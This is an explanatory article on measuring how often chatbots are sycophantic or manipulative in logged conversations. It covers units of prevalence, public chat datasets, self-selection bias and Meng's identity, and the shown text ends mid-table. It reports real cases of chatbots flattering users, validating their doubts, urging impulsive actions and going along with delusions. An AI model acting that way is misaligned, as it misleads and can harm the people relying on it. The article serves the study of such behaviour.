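# Estimating how common sycophancy and manipulation are from logged chatbot conversations

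## What an estimate from chat logs has to establish

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, about work, health, money and relationships. Researchers use the written records of these conversations, called logs, to estimate how often chatbots are sycophantic or manipulative. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. Manipulation is influencing a user's beliefs or choices by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting the user rather than by giving reasons. Labeling transcripts reliably requires more detailed definitions than these.

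How common sycophancy is depends on which conversations are sampled and what is counted. Published figures for real conversations include 9% and "more than 80%", which don't conflict because they measure different things. The 9% comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and covers conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The higher figure comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which counted chatbot messages in the logs of 19 people. All 19 logs came from users or families who reported psychological harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They chose these logs to describe such cases, so their figure can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy.

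Prevalence is the share of a stated set of units (messages, conversations or users) that show a behaviour in a stated period. A prevalence estimate therefore has to specify the behaviour, the unit, the population and the period. Social media companies have measured prevalence this way for some time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence at Pinterest as the fraction of user views on a given day that went to content violating a given policy. Pinterest counts views rather than items because an item may reach many people or none.

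### Why anyone wanted the number

An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 showed what can happen when nobody is tracking sycophancy. On Thursday 24 April the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Sunday staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any user's message. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

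Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material, and the results generally looked good. Live users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. A few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI later wrote that it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy".

User approval was a poor substitute for such a check, since people often enjoy being agreed with. The update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the shift. At Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Who's in Charge?*. Among conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often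 than usual. Complaints are also an unreliable measure. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, and they point out that some users do not report content they went looking for. An estimate therefore requires examining the conversations themselves, including those the user was happy with.

### One log, several rates

Suppose a log covers 100 users for one week. Ninety of them use the chatbot lightly, with two conversations each and five chatbot replies per conversation. The other ten have twelve conversations each, with twenty replies per conversation. Nine of the light users get a single sycophantic reply. Six of the heavy users get sycophancy in four of their conversations, five replies each time. (The numbers are invented.)

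| | Users | Conversations | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 100 | 300 | 3,300 |
| With any sycophancy | 15 | 33 | 129 |
| Prevalence | 15% | 11% | 3.9% |

All three percentages are correct, but there is no fixed factor for converting one into another. Without the nine light users' single bad replies, the rate per user would drop to 6%, below the rate per conversation, which would be 8%. The rate per reply would hardly change, at 3.6%. The differences between the three figures depend on how much the behaviour clusters in particular people and conversations, which a single percentage doesn't show.

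An estimate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The per-user figure is five times the per-message figure. These figures describe users more than the chatbot, but the choice of unit affects estimates of chatbot behaviour in the same way. The company's suicide figures (0.15% of users, 0.05% of messages) are harder to compare because they also differ in what they count. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

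The best unit depends on the question. A rate per user shows how many people a chatbot has flattered at least once, while a rate per reply is more useful to an engineer comparing two versions of a model. Sometimes the data allow only one unit. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Privacy rules restricted them to single transcripts, so they could give a rate per conversation but not per user. Influence that builds up over a month of separate chats would be hard to detect in such data.

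The choice of denominator can change a figure as much as the choice of unit. Anthropic drew a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 in which people sought personal guidance. The 9% sycophancy rate applies to those, which makes roughly 3,400 conversations. That is about 0.5% of the 639,000, and the true share could be higher because the reported verdicts cover only the guidance conversations. The rate is 25% among conversations about relationships and 38% among those about spirituality, and a newspaper could report any of these figures as "how often Claude is sycophantic".

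The period an estimate covers matters because a rate per user rises over a longer window, as more people have time to get at least one bad reply. Products also change quickly. The faulty GPT-4o update lasted only a few days, and an average over the whole of 2025 would have hidden it. Even a clear trend can be hard to explain. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for distortion rose in user-submitted conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the models had changed or the people sending feedback had.

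### Why a benchmark score is a different quantity

Most published numbers on sycophancy come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts chosen for their difficulty and used to compare models. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had one language model play a user who presses for a particular answer over five messages, while the model under test replied. They built each type of scenario twice and, where a trial model failed only one of the two versions, kept the one it failed. Eight widely used models failed between 26% and 64% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. These scores are good evidence about which models give way under pressure, but they do not estimate how often users meet sycophancy, because nobody knows how often real users press this way and the selection step favoured failure by design.

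Measured sycophancy also depends on how the model is accessed. Researchers usually send benchmark prompts through an API, the programming interface that companies sell to developers, whereas the public uses an app or website with its own system prompt and other additions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put identical prompts about personal conflicts to four chatbots by both routes. ChatGPT's rate, pooled over four kinds of sycophancy, was 63.6% through the API and 81.6% in the consumer interface. On one measure, how often the chatbot sided with whichever party to a quarrel was asking, DeepSeek's rate was higher through the API (82.3%) than in the consumer interface (43.0%). Because the gaps are this large and run in both directions, no standard correction could convert API results into consumer ones. A review that Klem and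 Peters cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had relied primarily on APIs.

After the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI began to publish both offline scores and measurements from real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline score on a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could provoke a bad reply. The score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. The card also reports a preliminary measurement on a random sample of replies to real users, in which the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The two measurements show improvements of roughly similar size, but neither shows how common sycophancy was in real conversations. The offline score comes from selected messages, so 0.145 does not mean that 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic. For real traffic, OpenAI published only the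 relative fall, and a 69% fall could take a rate from 10% to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

Real conversations are also less likely than invented prompts to be recognised by a model as a test. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026) observe in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations. They have to rely on public collections such as WildChat, whose users got free access to a chatbot and agreed to the release of their conversations. A rate measured in such a collection may not hold for other people, a problem familiar to survey researchers.

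### Who is in the log, and what label each conversation gets

Survey researchers divide the errors in an estimate into errors of representation, which concern who or what is in the sample, and errors of measurement, which concern the value recorded for each member. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) extends this division from questionnaires to the traces that people leave on online platforms. It also fits chat logs with little change. Representation then concerns which conversations are in the log, and measurement concerns whether each one has the right label.

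Whether a sample is representative depends on the target population, the full set of conversations or users that the estimate is supposed to describe. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) explains that in a probability sample, every member of that population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A company can draw such a sample from its own servers. Anthropic's random sample of a million conversations can support an estimate for Claude.ai in two months of 2026, but not for chatbots in general, and Anthropic cautions that Claude users are "not a representative population sample". Heavy users are also more likely to appear in a random sample of conversations. Filtering for unique users prevents any one of them from being counted many times, but heavy users are still more likely than light users to be included.

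The members of a nonprobability sample enter it by a process other than random selection, such as volunteering. Public chat logs are nearly always nonprobability samples. They are weakened by self-selection, because users decide whether a conversation is logged, shared or donated, and their decision may depend on what the conversation contains. The users in *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chats that people posted as public links, probably left out exchanges they did not consider appropriate or valuable. Someone whom a chatbot flattered into a foolish decision might well keep the transcript private. The participants in the study by Moore and colleagues came forward because something had gone wrong, so that sample is biased in the opposite direction.

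A large set of chat logs can still give a wrong estimate if it is not a random sample. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013) retells the standard example, the American presidential election of 1936. The *Literary Digest* magazine sent out 10 million straw ballots, got 2.3 million back and named the wrong winner, after calling every election since 1920 correctly. George Gallup named the right winner by filling quotas of different kinds of voter. But quota sampling is not probability sampling either, and in 1948 it led Gallup and two rival pollsters to the wrong winner. The report accepts inferences from nonprobability samples when researchers state their assumptions and those assumptions hold, which is much harder to check than whether a sample was drawn at random.

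Chat logs can contain an enormous amount of text from only a few people. Sen and colleagues warn against treating digital traces as though each came from a separate person. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people, so the sample size for any conclusion about people is 19.

Labelling conversations introduces measurement error. Hundreds of thousands of conversations are too many to read by hand, so researchers usually use a judge, which is a language model prompted to label conversations for a behaviour. They measure the judge's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it labels as cases, and its specificity, the share of non-cases that it labels as non-cases. The apparent prevalence is the share of conversations that the judge flags, before any correction.

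For rare behaviours, specificity matters most. If a behaviour is present in one item in a thousand and a judge wrongly flags one clean item in a thousand (a specificity of 99.9%), Dobi and colleagues calculate that about half of the flagged items will be false alarms and the apparent prevalence will be nearly double the true figure. The same error rate would barely change an estimate near 9%, but it could account for much of an estimate near one in a thousand, where Sharma and colleagues place the severe cases.

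The sample and the labels both have to be accurate before anyone can trust the rate, and improving one doesn't fix the other. Even perfect labels on the 19 delusional logs would describe only 19 unusual people. If a judge mislabels ordinary politeness as flattery, a perfectly random sample of a company's traffic would give a precise rate that counts politeness as sycophancy. The two errors can also cancel. If a log has too few sycophantic conversations and the judge flags too many, the estimated rate may be about right, but only until the mix of users or the judge changes.

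## Which chat logs exist and how conversations get into them

Researchers outside the AI companies mostly study a few public chat logs. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses several of them to describe what people ask about politics, but doesn't estimate what share of all AI users discuss politics, because none of the logs is a random sample. Each log is skewed differently, depending on how conversations get into it.

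### Free access in exchange for consent

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share machine-learning models. One used GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, and neither required an account. Visitors had to accept a data-collection agreement and then confirm a second message, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) quotes: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024 and holds 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About three-quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5. The largest groups of users were in the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%).

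Little else is known about who these people were. Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, thinks the service mainly attracted developers and others connected to IT. Gupta and colleagues suggest it may also have drawn people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted prohibited content. Those who already paid for ChatGPT presumably had less reason to use the service.

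The consent notice didn't stop people from discussing private matters. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to label 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, and almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic such as sexual preferences or drug use. They suspect that not needing a ChatGPT account even encouraged some sensitive or disallowed requests. Zhao and colleagues had already used software to remove names, phone numbers and email addresses, and had replaced each IP address with a code. A commercial detector still found identifying details in over 70% of the queries, most often the name of a person or organisation. Zhao and colleagues later removed more identifying details.

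Collection continued until July 2025 and came to include newer models such as GPT-4o and o1. The expanded log is called WildChat-4.8M. According to the dataset card for *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, the project began with 4,804,190 conversations and deleted those that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged for sexual content involving minors, which left 4,743,336. Researchers have to apply for access to that version. The version that anyone can download also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic and contains 3,199,860, a third fewer than the original total.

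Most of the missing third is probably erotica, because sexual content made up 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged in the first release. But the filter also flags harassment, violence and self-harm, so the open version may well lack conversations in which a chatbot encouraged someone's violent fantasy or went along with talk of suicide, which are among the cases that someone studying harmful validation would most want to see.

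### Visitors who came to compare models

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where people could try out chatbots. Visitors could talk to one model or put the same question to two at once, and in one mode the site hid the models' names. They consented by accepting the terms of use and did not have to register. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from about 210,000 IP addresses.

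The log covers 25 models, but 490,712 of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a version of the small open model that the site offered by default. Only 7,304 were with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. A sycophancy rate for the whole log would therefore mostly describe Vicuna. The rate also depends on why people visited the site. Someone who types a riddle to see which model solves it isn't looking for reassurance, so the chatbot has little occasion to flatter them.

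Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations but tried to remove any that contained personally identifiable information. Deleting whole conversations could leave fewer personal ones in the dataset, since people describing a family quarrel are more likely to name someone than people asking for a recipe. Some names were evidently replaced with placeholders instead, and Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, found such placeholders in 28% of the conversations.

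The same website, by then well known as Chatbot Arena, later produced a set of 135,634 votes with transcripts, from April to July 2025. Its models are more recent, but each record is a visitor's judgement between two anonymous models, often in the middle of a longer session. If visitors continued after voting, the site picked a new pair of models and gave them the earlier conversation. A long session can therefore contain replies from several models, so it is poorly suited to studying flattery that builds up between one person and one assistant.

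### Links that users made public

ShareChat collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 by searching the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, for the addresses of chats that people had shared. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of them, and Perplexity, Grok and Gemini for nearly all the rest. Only 946 are with Claude. A conversation could be included only if its user had made a public link to it and the archive had recorded the address. These users had not signed up for a study.

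ShareChat's users decided to share their conversations only after having them. *ShareChat* presents this as an advantage over WildChat, whose users knew from the start that others might read what they typed and may have behaved differently. But ShareChat's users could also choose which conversations to share. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in the first WildChat release. ShareChat conversations are also longer, averaging 4.6 turns against 1.6 in WildChat-4.8M (a turn is one user message and its reply). ShareChat could therefore have a higher rate of sycophancy per conversation even if the rate per reply were the same in both logs.

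Users push back more often in ShareChat as well. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used one language model to label how people responded to chatbots' claims and recommendations in both logs. Users questioned or disputed them in 30.3% of cases in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. This matters for measuring sycophancy because each objection gives the chatbot a chance to cave in. The gap may come from the models rather than the users, since the two logs contain different models and worse answers would also provoke more objections.

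ShareGPT, an older dataset similar to ShareChat, contains ChatGPT conversations that people posted to a website of the same name. The newer *sharetrawl* extends ShareChat to 244,484 conversations from nine platforms. It includes toxic output, and its maintainers approve each access request by hand.

### Donated histories and rated conversations

Researchers can also recruit people to donate their chat histories. This is the best way to see a long relationship with one assistant. The 19 logs of delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied average more than 20,000 messages per person, while the average IP address in the first WildChat release contributed about five conversations. But donating a chat history is a lot to ask of someone, and the collections tend to be small or to cover an unusual group. Donors may also withhold or delete embarrassing chats.

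ShareLM, a browser plugin, makes it easier for people to contribute their conversations. Other projects recruit people to chat or study a specific group. Suh and Chang left out PRISM and ThoughtTrace, two of these collections, because neither had 50,000 conversations left after filtering. They also left out StudyChat because it covers students doing coursework.

Conversations that users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually stay with the company that runs the chatbot, and they come only from users who choose to rate. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations at Anthropic received a thumbs-up more often than usual. A company that read only the conversations rated thumbs-down would therefore probably underestimate the problem, while one that read only those rated thumbs-up would probably overestimate it.

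### Random samples held by companies

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses a random sample of 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample covers the free plan and two paid plans, so it includes paying users, whom free public services are likely to miss. It excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for longer tasks that the model carries out itself. The researchers first tested their categories on 10,000 WildChat conversations, and Anthropic then ran the analysis on its private traffic. For comparison, *Where can AI be used?* (2026) lists studies with about 200,000 conversations from Microsoft and about a million from OpenAI.

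Users don't volunteer for the samples that companies take from their own chat logs. Microsoft, for instance, relies on its general privacy statement to use conversations. Outsiders usually see only totals, so they can't relabel the conversations using a different definition of sycophancy.

AI use also looks more concentrated in company logs than in surveys of workers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) reports that the top 5% of work tasks account for 57% of use in chat-based data but 19% in a survey of American workers. Surveys and logs count use differently, which may explain part of the gap.

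The public logs leave out some people and products that matter a great deal for sycophancy. WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat do not cover Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, and Gupta and colleagues cite a report that over half of them belong to Generation Z or Generation Alpha. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M did not require accounts, so researchers can't tell from these logs how many users were children.

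The logs also lack data on memory, the facts that many chatbots now store about a user and use in later conversations. The services behind WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M had no user profiles. ShareChat preserves details such as cited sources and timestamps, but has no field for stored facts about the user. Flattery that relies on these facts would therefore be hard to detect in these logs.

### Templates, duplicates and shared addresses

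Programs as well as people send messages to free chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) searched WildChat-4.8M for templates, defined as 500-character openings that at least 100 conversations share word for word. They found 774, which account for 39% of the log. The most common template, which opens 200,698 conversations (6% of the log), is an instruction to play "an AI named Zexy" in a gaming group chat and to add emoji. Somebody had apparently connected the free service to their own chatbot. A judge that misclassified this template's playful tone as flattery could add as much as six percentage points to the apparent prevalence of sycophancy.

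Nine of the ten most common templates surged after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson analysed only conversations from before that month. This avoids most of the automated traffic but excludes the latest eleven months of the log. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a similar problem on a smaller scale, as Zheng and colleagues noticed clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted in batches.

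Cleaning can remove much of a chat log. Suh and Chang kept only English conversations, removed exact duplicates, and filtered out prompts whose opening contained a seven-word sequence found more than 100 times in the same log. They also removed some conversations that appeared in more than one log.

| Log | Records at the start | English | Left after cleaning | Share of English left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
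| WildChat-1M | 837,989 | 473,246 | 285,771 | 60% |
| WildChat-4.8M | 3,199,860 | 1,672,053 | 225,212 | 13% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 766,545 | 415,087 | 54% |
| Chatbot Arena, 2025 | 135,634 | 60,810 | 57,184 | 94% |
| ShareChat | 129,584 | 79,453 | 75,254 | 95% |
| ShareGPT | 76,920 | 54,352 | 50,790 | 93% |

The figure for WildChat-4.8M is low partly because the expanded log contains the earlier one, and Suh and Chang counted the overlap only once. Their seven-word rule is also strict. In a log of a million conversations, more than 100 people might well begin with "can you write me a story about", and the rule would remove their conversations along with those sent by scripts.

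The starting figure for WildChat-1M is also about 200,000 below the number in the original release. Counts of its English conversations vary too. Gupta and colleagues had 573,453, while *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) began with 478,498. It then dropped immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify before sampling 100,000. That may suit a study of everyday failures, but a sycophancy rate from the same sample would leave out WildChat's adversarial and explicit conversations.

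Counting people is even harder because the only identifier is an IP address. Hundreds of people in an office or university may share one address, while one person may use several. Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses, under 0.2% of the total, but about 677,000 conversations, a fifth of the log. Some of these addresses may have belonged to individual, very heavy users, who are the most likely to have formed a habit of relying on a chatbot. To account for people who use several addresses, Gupta and colleagues merged addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users.

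These choices can change which uses of chatbots appear most common. Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of the English conversations in the first WildChat release involved fiction, but the share fell to 7.1% when they allowed only one conversation per user. In the smaller samples that Mireshghallah and colleagues studied, writing stories was the most common task until they limited each address to one conversation and removed repeated openings, after which explanation came first. A rate of sycophancy per conversation in WildChat would therefore depend heavily on how chatbots respond to a small number of users who write a lot of fiction.

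### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with private traffic from Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. They studied conversations in Copilot's English-language interface between April and September 2024, excluding anyone who had used it in the previous three months. They randomly sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day. They also followed a separate sample of 11,905 users, made up of about 250 for each number of active days from one to 49 and about 250 who were active on 50 or more days. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the conversations from both services by topic and purpose.

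The table gives the share of conversations on selected topics. Light users were active on one to ten days and heavy users on 26 or more.

| Topic | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
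| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Religion and philosophy | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Even light users of WildChat wrote fiction and code far more often than heavy users of Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson also compared WildChat as a whole with Copilot's light and heavy users, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For topics, the divergence was 0.28 from light users and 0.19 from heavy ones. For the purpose of the conversation, such as looking up a fact or generating text, it was 0.34 and 0.26. WildChat was therefore closer to Copilot's heavy users, though not very close to either group.

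Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use of AI, which is a slightly stronger claim than a comparison with one product, Copilot, can support. Simple factual lookups made up 62% of Copilot's tasks at the start of the period and 49% at the end, as one would expect from a chatbot attached to a search engine. ChatGPT's users may be closer to WildChat's, or may differ in some other way.

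The topic mix could push a sycophancy rate in either direction. Suppose a chatbot is sycophantic in 1% of conversations about programming and creative writing and in 5% of all others. (These rates are invented.) The overall rate would be 4.7% with the topic shares of Copilot's light users and 3.6% with those of WildChat's light users. But chatbots may be especially prone to overpraising people's stories. If the rate were 10% for creative writing and 2% for everything else, the overall rate would be 2.3% with Copilot's mix and 3.7% with WildChat's.

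The comparison is less informative about spirituality and personal relationships, the topics where Anthropic found the most sycophancy. Religion and philosophy, the nearest category to spirituality, makes up almost the same share of conversations on both services. The list of 30 topics has no category for personal relationships, so a conversation about whether to leave a partner could fall under health, small talk or "other".

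Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits over six months, while users as a group changed about three times as much. Most of the group's shift came from new users with different habits. A rise in sycophancy from one year to the next could also come from new users.

### Differences that topics do not explain

Suh and Chang tested whether a computer could identify which log a conversation came from. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections: the six in the cleaning table and HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with models. They hid the chatbots' replies and deleted telltale marks such as name placeholders. They then used a language model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, and trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the source from those numbers.

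The classifier was right 53.3% of the time, against 14.3% for random guessing. Conversations from the paid crowdworkers were the easiest to recognise. The classifier could also separate related logs, where guessing would give 50%. It told ShareChat from ShareGPT with 86.8% accuracy and LMSYS-Chat-1M from the later Arena set with 77.4%. The two WildChat releases were the hardest to tell apart, at 62.8%. In a three-way test with WildChat-1M, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, accuracy was 72.5% with all the user's messages and 68.8% with only the first, so most of the difference is present before the chatbot replies.

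Some of the difference between logs comes from what users ask for. Requests for advice or recommendations appeared in 57% of ShareGPT conversations but only 29% of those in WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M. That could affect how common sycophancy is, since a chatbot asked for advice can tell users what they want to hear. When Suh and Chang chose subsets of the three logs that matched on topic, kind of task, how users followed up, and average length, the classifier's accuracy at telling two logs apart fell by only three to six percentage points, to between 75% and 83%.

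Matching conversations by classifier score instead worked better, because it also reduced the differences in task and topic. Between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, the gap in the mix of tasks fell from 13.1 points to 1.6, close to the 1.3 expected between two random halves of one log. The classifier had evidently picked up most of the differences that the categories describe, along with other differences that they miss. So giving two logs the same mix of topics would not make their users alike.

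A classifier can reach high accuracy by using quirks of wording that make no difference to a chatbot's reply, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that these differences affect the chatbot's behaviour. Suh and Chang have some evidence that the differences can affect it. They trained models to imitate the users in each log, then had these simulated users bring the same 100 maths problems to the same chatbot. The chatbot solved 9.6% of the problems with the simulated WildChat users and 26.8% with the simulated ShareChat users. Suh and Chang did not measure sycophancy, but if the way people explain a maths problem can nearly triple a chatbot's success rate, the way they describe a quarrel or a business plan may well affect how readily it agrees with them.

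## Why a large self-selected log can give the wrong rate

A self-selected log gives the wrong rate of sycophancy when sycophantic conversations are more likely, or less likely, than others to end up in it. Suppose a share p of all conversations is sycophantic. Those conversations enter the log with chance a, and all others enter with chance b. The rate in the log is then:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The numerator is the share of all conversations that are both sycophantic and in the log. The denominator is the share that are in the log at all. If the true rate is 1%, the formula gives these results:

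| a/b | Rate in the log | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50% | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00% | 0 |
| 1.3 | 1.30% | +0.30 |
| 3 | 2.94% | +1.94 |

The error depends only on the ratio a/b. If ten times as many users of every kind took part, a and b would both rise tenfold and the log would show the same wrong rate. The odds in the log (cases divided by non-cases) are always a/b times the true odds. For a rare behaviour, this makes the logged rate roughly a/b times the true rate. For a common behaviour, the factor is smaller. For example, if a/b is 3, a true rate of 50% appears as 75%.

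### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the same error into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the rate in the log minus the true rate.

- ρ is the correlation, across all conversations, between entering the log and being sycophantic. It is positive if the log has too many sycophantic conversations and negative if it has too few. Meng treats it as the measure of data quality.
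- f is the share of all conversations that the log contains. The middle factor measures data quantity, and it falls to zero as the log approaches the whole population.
- σ is the standard deviation of the behaviour, which for a yes-or-no property is √(p(1 − p)). It measures how hard the problem is. If every conversation were sycophantic, or none were, σ would be zero and reading a single conversation would give the right answer.

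To derive the formula, let R be 1 if a conversation is in the log and 0 if not, and let G be 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if not. The rate in the log is the average of R × G over all conversations, divided by f, the average of R. Subtracting the true rate leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle factor.

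The identity holds for any log, regardless of why users share their conversations, but it assumes that every label is correct.

Suppose people have a billion conversations with chatbots, 1% of which are sycophantic, and a log contains a million of the conversations, so f is 0.001. Suppose also that ρ is only 0.001. The middle factor is about 31.6 and σ is about 0.0995, so the error is about 0.31 percentage points and the rate in the log is 1.31%.

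A simple random sample of about 1,000 conversations would typically miss the overall rate by as much as the log of a million does. The log's effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would give the same expected squared error, is therefore about 1,000. For a large population, the effective sample size is approximately f / ((1 − f)ρ²).

The two formulas describe the same selection. Meng shows that for a yes-or-no property:

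ρ = (a − b) × √(p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f)))

In the example, this makes a − b about 0.00032. About 131 of every 100,000 sycophantic conversations enter the log, compared with about 100 of every 100,000 others. The ratio a/b is therefore about 1.3, an imbalance that could easily go unnoticed. The correlation is tiny because nearly all conversations of either kind stay out of the log.

Larger imbalances reduce the effective sample size of a large log much further. With a true rate of 1%, a ratio of 0.5 reduces it to about 400 random conversations, and a ratio of 3 to about 26. The reduction is also greater for more common behaviours. With a true rate of 9%, a ratio of only 1.3 reduces the effective sample size to about 143.

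Random sampling avoids the problem by keeping ρ small. In a simple random sample from N conversations, the size of ρ is typically about 1/√N, or 0.00003 when N is a billion. The ρ in the example is about thirty times larger. When users select themselves, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows. If ρ and f stay fixed, the ratio of the log's error to the error expected from a random sample of the same size therefore grows with √N.

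Even a log that covers a large part of the population can be no more accurate than a small random sample. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, a dataset covering half the population has an effective sample size of at most 400. Public chat logs cover far less than half. WildChat's 4.8 million conversations would be less than 1% of a single week's total even if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had only one conversation a week.

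Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. He compared a large online survey with the results in each state and found a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and voting for Donald Trump. He then imagined combining polls that reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. With that correlation, the combined poll would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 voters. A small difference in response rates would produce this correlation, with about 0.95% of Trump's voters answering and 1.05% of everyone else.

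For Hillary Clinton's supporters, the correlations in the same survey centred on zero. So a dataset can be accurate on one question and very inaccurate on another. A chat log with the right share of programming conversations could still have the wrong share of sycophantic ones.

### Confidence intervals around the wrong rate

Researchers usually report a rate with a 95% confidence interval, which narrows as the sample grows. The usual formula for the interval accounts only for how much the rate would vary if they collected the same number of conversations again in the same way. A second batch of volunteers would be unrepresentative in the same way as the first, so the interval leaves out the error from self-selection.

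In the example, the true rate is 1% and the log's rate is 1.31%. The table shows what happens as researchers label more of the log.

| Conversations labelled | Typical 95% interval | Contains the true 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.61% to 2.02% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1.09% to 1.54% | No |
| 100,000 | 1.24% to 1.39% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 1.29% to 1.34% | No |

With 1,000 labels, the interval is wide enough to contain the true rate despite the bias. More labels narrow the interval around the log's own rate, 1.31%, rather than the true rate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A large set of labels can still help describe the log or find rare examples in it.

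Researchers can't estimate the size of this error from the log alone, because ρ depends on the conversations that are missing. They need outside information, such as an election result, an official count or a company's own traffic.

### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

COVID-19 vaccination was an unusually good test of survey accuracy because governments counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys with counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). All three surveys estimated the share of American adults who had received a first dose.

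| Survey | Approximate responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
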